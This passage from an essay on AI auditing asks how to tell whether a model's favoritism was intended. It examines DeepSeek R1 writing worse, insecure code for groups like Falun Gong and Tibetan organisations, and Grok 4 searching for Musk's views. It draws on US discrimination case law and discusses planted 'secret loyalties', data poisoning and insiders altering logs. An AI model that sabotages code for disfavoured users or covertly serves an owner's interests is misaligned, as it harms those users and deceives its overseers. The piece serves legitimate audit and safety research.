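CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to determine why the code got worse. It considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 specifically to write insecure code, and favors emergent misalignment as an explanation. Training the model to follow the Party's line may have taught it to associate names such as Falun Gong with something bad, which then lowered the quality of its code. The Post's report gives two other explanations. R1 may be sabotaging code on government orders, or its training data may contain worse code from regions like Tibet. Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* says that DeepSeek had not responded to the Post's questions.

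The Islamic State figure supports CrowdStrike's explanation over sabotage. The largest reported drop in quality was for a group that Western models also refuse to help, so the worst code may go to groups the model has learned to treat as bad. In one of CrowdStrike's examples, R1's code for a Tibetan financial institution had serious security flaws but was also invalid PHP. An attacker would need the code to run, so this example fits generally poor work better than a deliberate backdoor, although it is only one case.

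CrowdStrike also reports similar, often more extreme, biases in a Llama model that DeepSeek fine-tuned on R1's answers. If the original Llama doesn't have these biases, they must have come from fine-tuning on R1's answers, and poor Tibetan code in DeepSeek's own pretraining data could not be the direct cause.

CrowdStrike's explanation, emergent misalignment, remains a hypothesis. Most published experiments on it train models on harmful examples, such as insecure code or poisonous recipes, while CrowdStrike's explanation starts with political censorship. Researchers could test the explanation by fine-tuning a clean model on refusals and stock statements about Falun Gong, with no code in the data, and then asking it to program for Falun Gong and for a comparable group. If it wrote worse code for Falun Gong, the insecure code could plausibly be an unforeseen generalization of censorship, even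 if the censorship itself was deliberate.

### Grok 4 and Elon Musk's views

In July 2025, users noticed that xAI's Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, reproduced this on his first attempt. He asked Grok which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians and requested a one-word answer. The model searched the social network X for Musk's posts about the conflict, wrote in its reasoning that his stance "could provide context, given his influence", and answered "Israel".

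Grok readily repeated its system prompt, which didn't mention Musk and told the model to look for sources representing all sides. This was evidence against the most obvious explanation, a hidden instruction. Willison guessed that the model had information about who built it and who owned the company, and looked for the owner's views when a question asked for its own opinion. At another user's suggestion, he then replaced "who do you support" with "who should one support". This time the model ran five searches and produced a long comparison of both sides' arguments.

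xAI gave much the same explanation four days later. When asked "What do you think?", it wrote, the model reasons that an AI has no opinion, but, knowing that xAI made it, searches for what the company or Musk has said "to align itself with the company". xAI then added a line to the system prompt telling Grok not to base its answers on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or past versions of Grok.

A company has good reason to call such behavior unintended, so its statement alone is weak evidence. But xAI's explanation implies that a less personal question should stop the searches for Musk, and Willison had seen this happen before xAI gave that explanation. His evidence is limited because he ran each wording only about once, and another user who asked the original question saw the model search for Grok's own past statements and answer "Palestine". A better test would ask both versions many times.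 It would also tell the model that a different company had built it, as in the tests of favoritism toward a model's own maker.

Even that test would not show whether xAI had rewarded agreement with Musk during training. If changing the system prompt stops the behavior, the original prompt still may not have caused it, since an instruction can suppress a tendency in the weights. Documents might have helped, but Nolan (2025) reported in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* that xAI had released the model without a system card, the report in which developers usually describe a model's safety testing.

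### How American courts infer intent

Courts face a similar problem when an employer denies discriminating. Few employers write down such a motive, so the US Supreme Court set out a way to prove it indirectly in McDonnell Douglas v. Green (1973). The worker first shows that he belongs to a protected group, that he was qualified, and that the employer rejected him but kept looking for people with similar qualifications. The employer must then give a legitimate reason, which the worker can try to show is a pretext. Green had taken part in protests against the company, and the Court said it would be especially relevant if the company had kept white employees who had done something comparably serious. Lawyers call such employees comparators, and they serve the same purpose as matched controls.

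In Reeves v. Sanderson Plumbing (2000), the US Supreme Court held that a jury may, but doesn't have to, infer discrimination from the worker's initial showing together with evidence that the employer's stated reason is false.

An auditor could follow the same steps by showing that a model treats company A better than similar companies, asking the developer why, and testing the answer. If the developer attributes the difference to press coverage, but A's coverage is no better than its rivals', that explanation fails.

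In Furnco v. Waters (1978), the Supreme Court reasoned that an unexplained rejection suggests discrimination because people in business seldom act for no reason at all. An unexplained asymmetry in a language model is much weaker evidence of intent, because models often treat names differently without anyone having had a reason. An explanation that proves wrong is also weaker evidence when it comes from a developer, since an employer normally knows why it turned someone down, while a developer may honestly guess wrong about its own model.

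The law also distinguishes intending an effect from foreseeing it. Massachusetts gave military veterans priority for state jobs, which overwhelmingly benefited men. In Personnel Administrator v. Feeney (1979), the Supreme Court held that legislators' awareness of this effect did not make the policy unconstitutional sex discrimination. The policy would have been unconstitutional if legislators had chosen it at least partly "because of" its effect on women, not merely "in spite of" that effect. By that standard, a developer who used A's transcripts only for their politeness did not intend to favor A, even if the developer foresaw the preference.

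### Records that could show a purpose

The best evidence of purpose is usually inside the developer. The following kinds are in rough order of how directly they bear on intent:

| Evidence | What would suggest intent | An innocent possibility |
|---|---|---|
| Reward criteria and instructions to raters | A rule to score answers higher when they favor A | The rule belonged to a research project, and its data leaked into the product |
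| Change logs | An employee added pro-A examples and avoided the usual review | The employee was in a hurry |
| Testimony | An engineer describes an order to favor A | The engineer misunderstood or has a grievance |
| Training data | Many examples praise A, and none praise its rivals | A supplier provided them in bulk |
| Behavior across unlike tasks | The model favors A in advice, code and translation, especially when A has much at stake | One general association with A affects all these tasks |

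Reward criteria and rater instructions are the strongest evidence of intent because they record what the developer wanted. Change logs show who made a change and when, but may not include the reason. Training data is excellent evidence of what caused a behavior, especially if retraining without the suspect examples removes it. It is weaker evidence of intent because a developer could include such examples by accident, and thirty censored answers copied from another model were enough to make a Qwen model censor most questions about Taiwan. Testimony varies most in strength, and an admission that harms the speaker deserves far more weight than a company's denial.

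Outsiders often have only a model's behavior as evidence. Behavior suggests intent most strongly when the tasks have nothing in common except the principal's interests, because bad press about A's rivals in the training data is then a poor explanation for the pattern. The evidence on R1 is weaker, because its refusals and insecure code for disfavored groups could both follow from one negative association, and CrowdStrike did not test whether R1 writes better code for organizations that the Chinese Communist Party favors.

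*How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?*, an essay on hidden goals in AI systems, argues that planting a loyalty requires tampering with data, ratings or weights, which can leave traces in logs and commit histories, whereas an accidental loyalty involves no tampering. The essay also suggests judging a loyalty by how likely it was to arise by chance. Loyalty to an obscure employee is stronger evidence of intent than loyalty to a famous chief executive, because the training data contains much more about the executive. A loyalty that seems designed to escape detection is stronger evidence than either. Grok's searches for Musk were visible to any user who opened its reasoning, which counts against a planned deception.

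The State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a national standard that DeepSeek helped draft, requires written rules for the people who label training data. At least one reviewer has to approve each piece of safety data, and companies should store that data separately. An investigator with access could ask for these records and search them for Falun Gong. Missing records would not prove that nobody trained the behavior deliberately, since an insider who can alter the training data may also be able to alter the logs.

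The 2025 standard took effect in November, ten months after R1's release, so it can't show what DeepSeek did when training R1. An earlier version, TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), predates the model. The 2025 standard requires companies to refuse obviously extreme questions and obvious attempts to elicit illegal or unhealthy content, and to answer everything else. It does not require insecure code. If R1 refuses routine programming requests that the rules don't require it to refuse, those refusals look more like a by-product of political training than its goal.

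### Whether intent matters to the people affected

Insecure software leaves a Tibetan clinic equally exposed whether or not DeepSeek planned the flaw. One could therefore argue that auditors should stop trying to infer intent and focus on the harm. American employment law partly follows this approach. In Griggs v. Duke Power (1971), the Supreme Court held that a hiring requirement can be unlawful even without intent to discriminate if it excludes far more Black than white applicants and is unrelated to the job.

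Evidence that a model writes worse code for some groups is enough to justify warning users or withdrawing the model, even without proof of motive. The essay on secret loyalties likewise recommends that developers look for accidental loyalties as well as planted ones. If accidental loyalties are common, an employee who planted a loyalty on purpose can dismiss a suspicious result as another accident.

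Intent still matters for deciding whom to blame and what to fix. The threat of punishment can deter a person but not a training process. Wrongly accusing a company or government of sabotage can do serious damage, and may discourage developers from reporting problems in their own models. If the preference was an accident, the developer can correct the data, retrain and test again. If an employee planted it, they may be able to plant it again during retraining, so the developer also has to revoke their access, examine every other model they worked on, and have somebody else check the repair.
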